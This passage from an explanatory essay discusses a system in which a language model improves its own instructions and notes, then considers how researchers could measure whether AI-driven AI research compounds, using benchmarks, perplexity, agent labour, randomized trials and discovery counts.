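2. A copy acting as the learner studies the failures and works out what was missing or went wrong.
3. The learner edits the instructions and notes.
4. It tries the affected tasks again, together with some that already worked, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones.

On tasks held back for testing, the share that the system got fully right rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The models and the software that ran them stayed the same, so all the gains came from text that each model had written for itself.

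Recursa therefore supports a version of the unaided claim in which the maker is a model and the product is the same model with better notes. It is also partly recursive, because the learner records what it has found out about its own attempts at improvement, and later rounds can use those records. To test whether improvement compounds, one would compare two learners on new tasks, one with these records and one without, and measure how much work each needs for the same gain. A higher score on legal questions doesn't show compounding, because a system may get much better at law without getting better at learning. Zhu and colleagues leave changes to the model for future work, so the model at the centre of the loop stays fixed, as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

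### What a measurement of compounding would need

To test the compounding claim properly, researchers need a standard that stays the same from one model to the next, but most tests do not remain useful long enough to provide one. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the jump in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was worth 2.86 doublings in the length of task a model can complete half the time, which would raise it from 12 hours to about 87. METR's tests could only establish that the figure was at least 16 hours, because they did not include enough longer tasks.

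In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would not run out in this way. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For N tokens, the measure is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each correct token)

A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.8 is equivalent to a choice among 2.2.

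Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in that time, mostly through later training and longer reasoning, which the measure doesn't capture. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

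A measurement would also have to include all the work, by both staff and AI agents. Suppose one improvement takes 100 months of staff time and 1,000 months of agents' time, and the next, equally large one takes 80 and 5,000. Whether progress has become easier depends on how one counts the agents' work, and Anthropic now runs tens of thousands of agents. METR's finding that training computation did not grow faster doesn't answer this question, because training computation is only part of what goes into an improvement.

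The work that AI replaced is harder to establish, because nobody can watch the same company develop the same model without AI. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Their experiment could be adapted by randomly assigning some teams the newest model and others an older one. This would avoid asking anyone to work without AI, a request that damaged METR's second study of programmers.

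Counting discoveries is another way to avoid relying on people's impressions. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. But such counts also rise when the search uses more people or computers. They also leave out the methods that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for building the next model.

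To show that improvement compounds, a measurement has to cover several generations of tools. A 1.9-fold speedup in the first year could be a single jump or the start of a compounding series. After three years, research would be 1.9 times as fast as at the start in the first case and nearly seven times as fast in the second. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's result makes that easier to take seriously, but one measured acceleration doesn't show whether the gains will compound. The successive estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 don't show the pace rising either, because the second included more models.

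Companies already have some of the necessary information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how research spending is divided between people and computers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's staff numbers, efficiency records and spending on agents over time. These records are close to what a test of compounding requires, but the public report omits most of the evidence the researchers found most useful.
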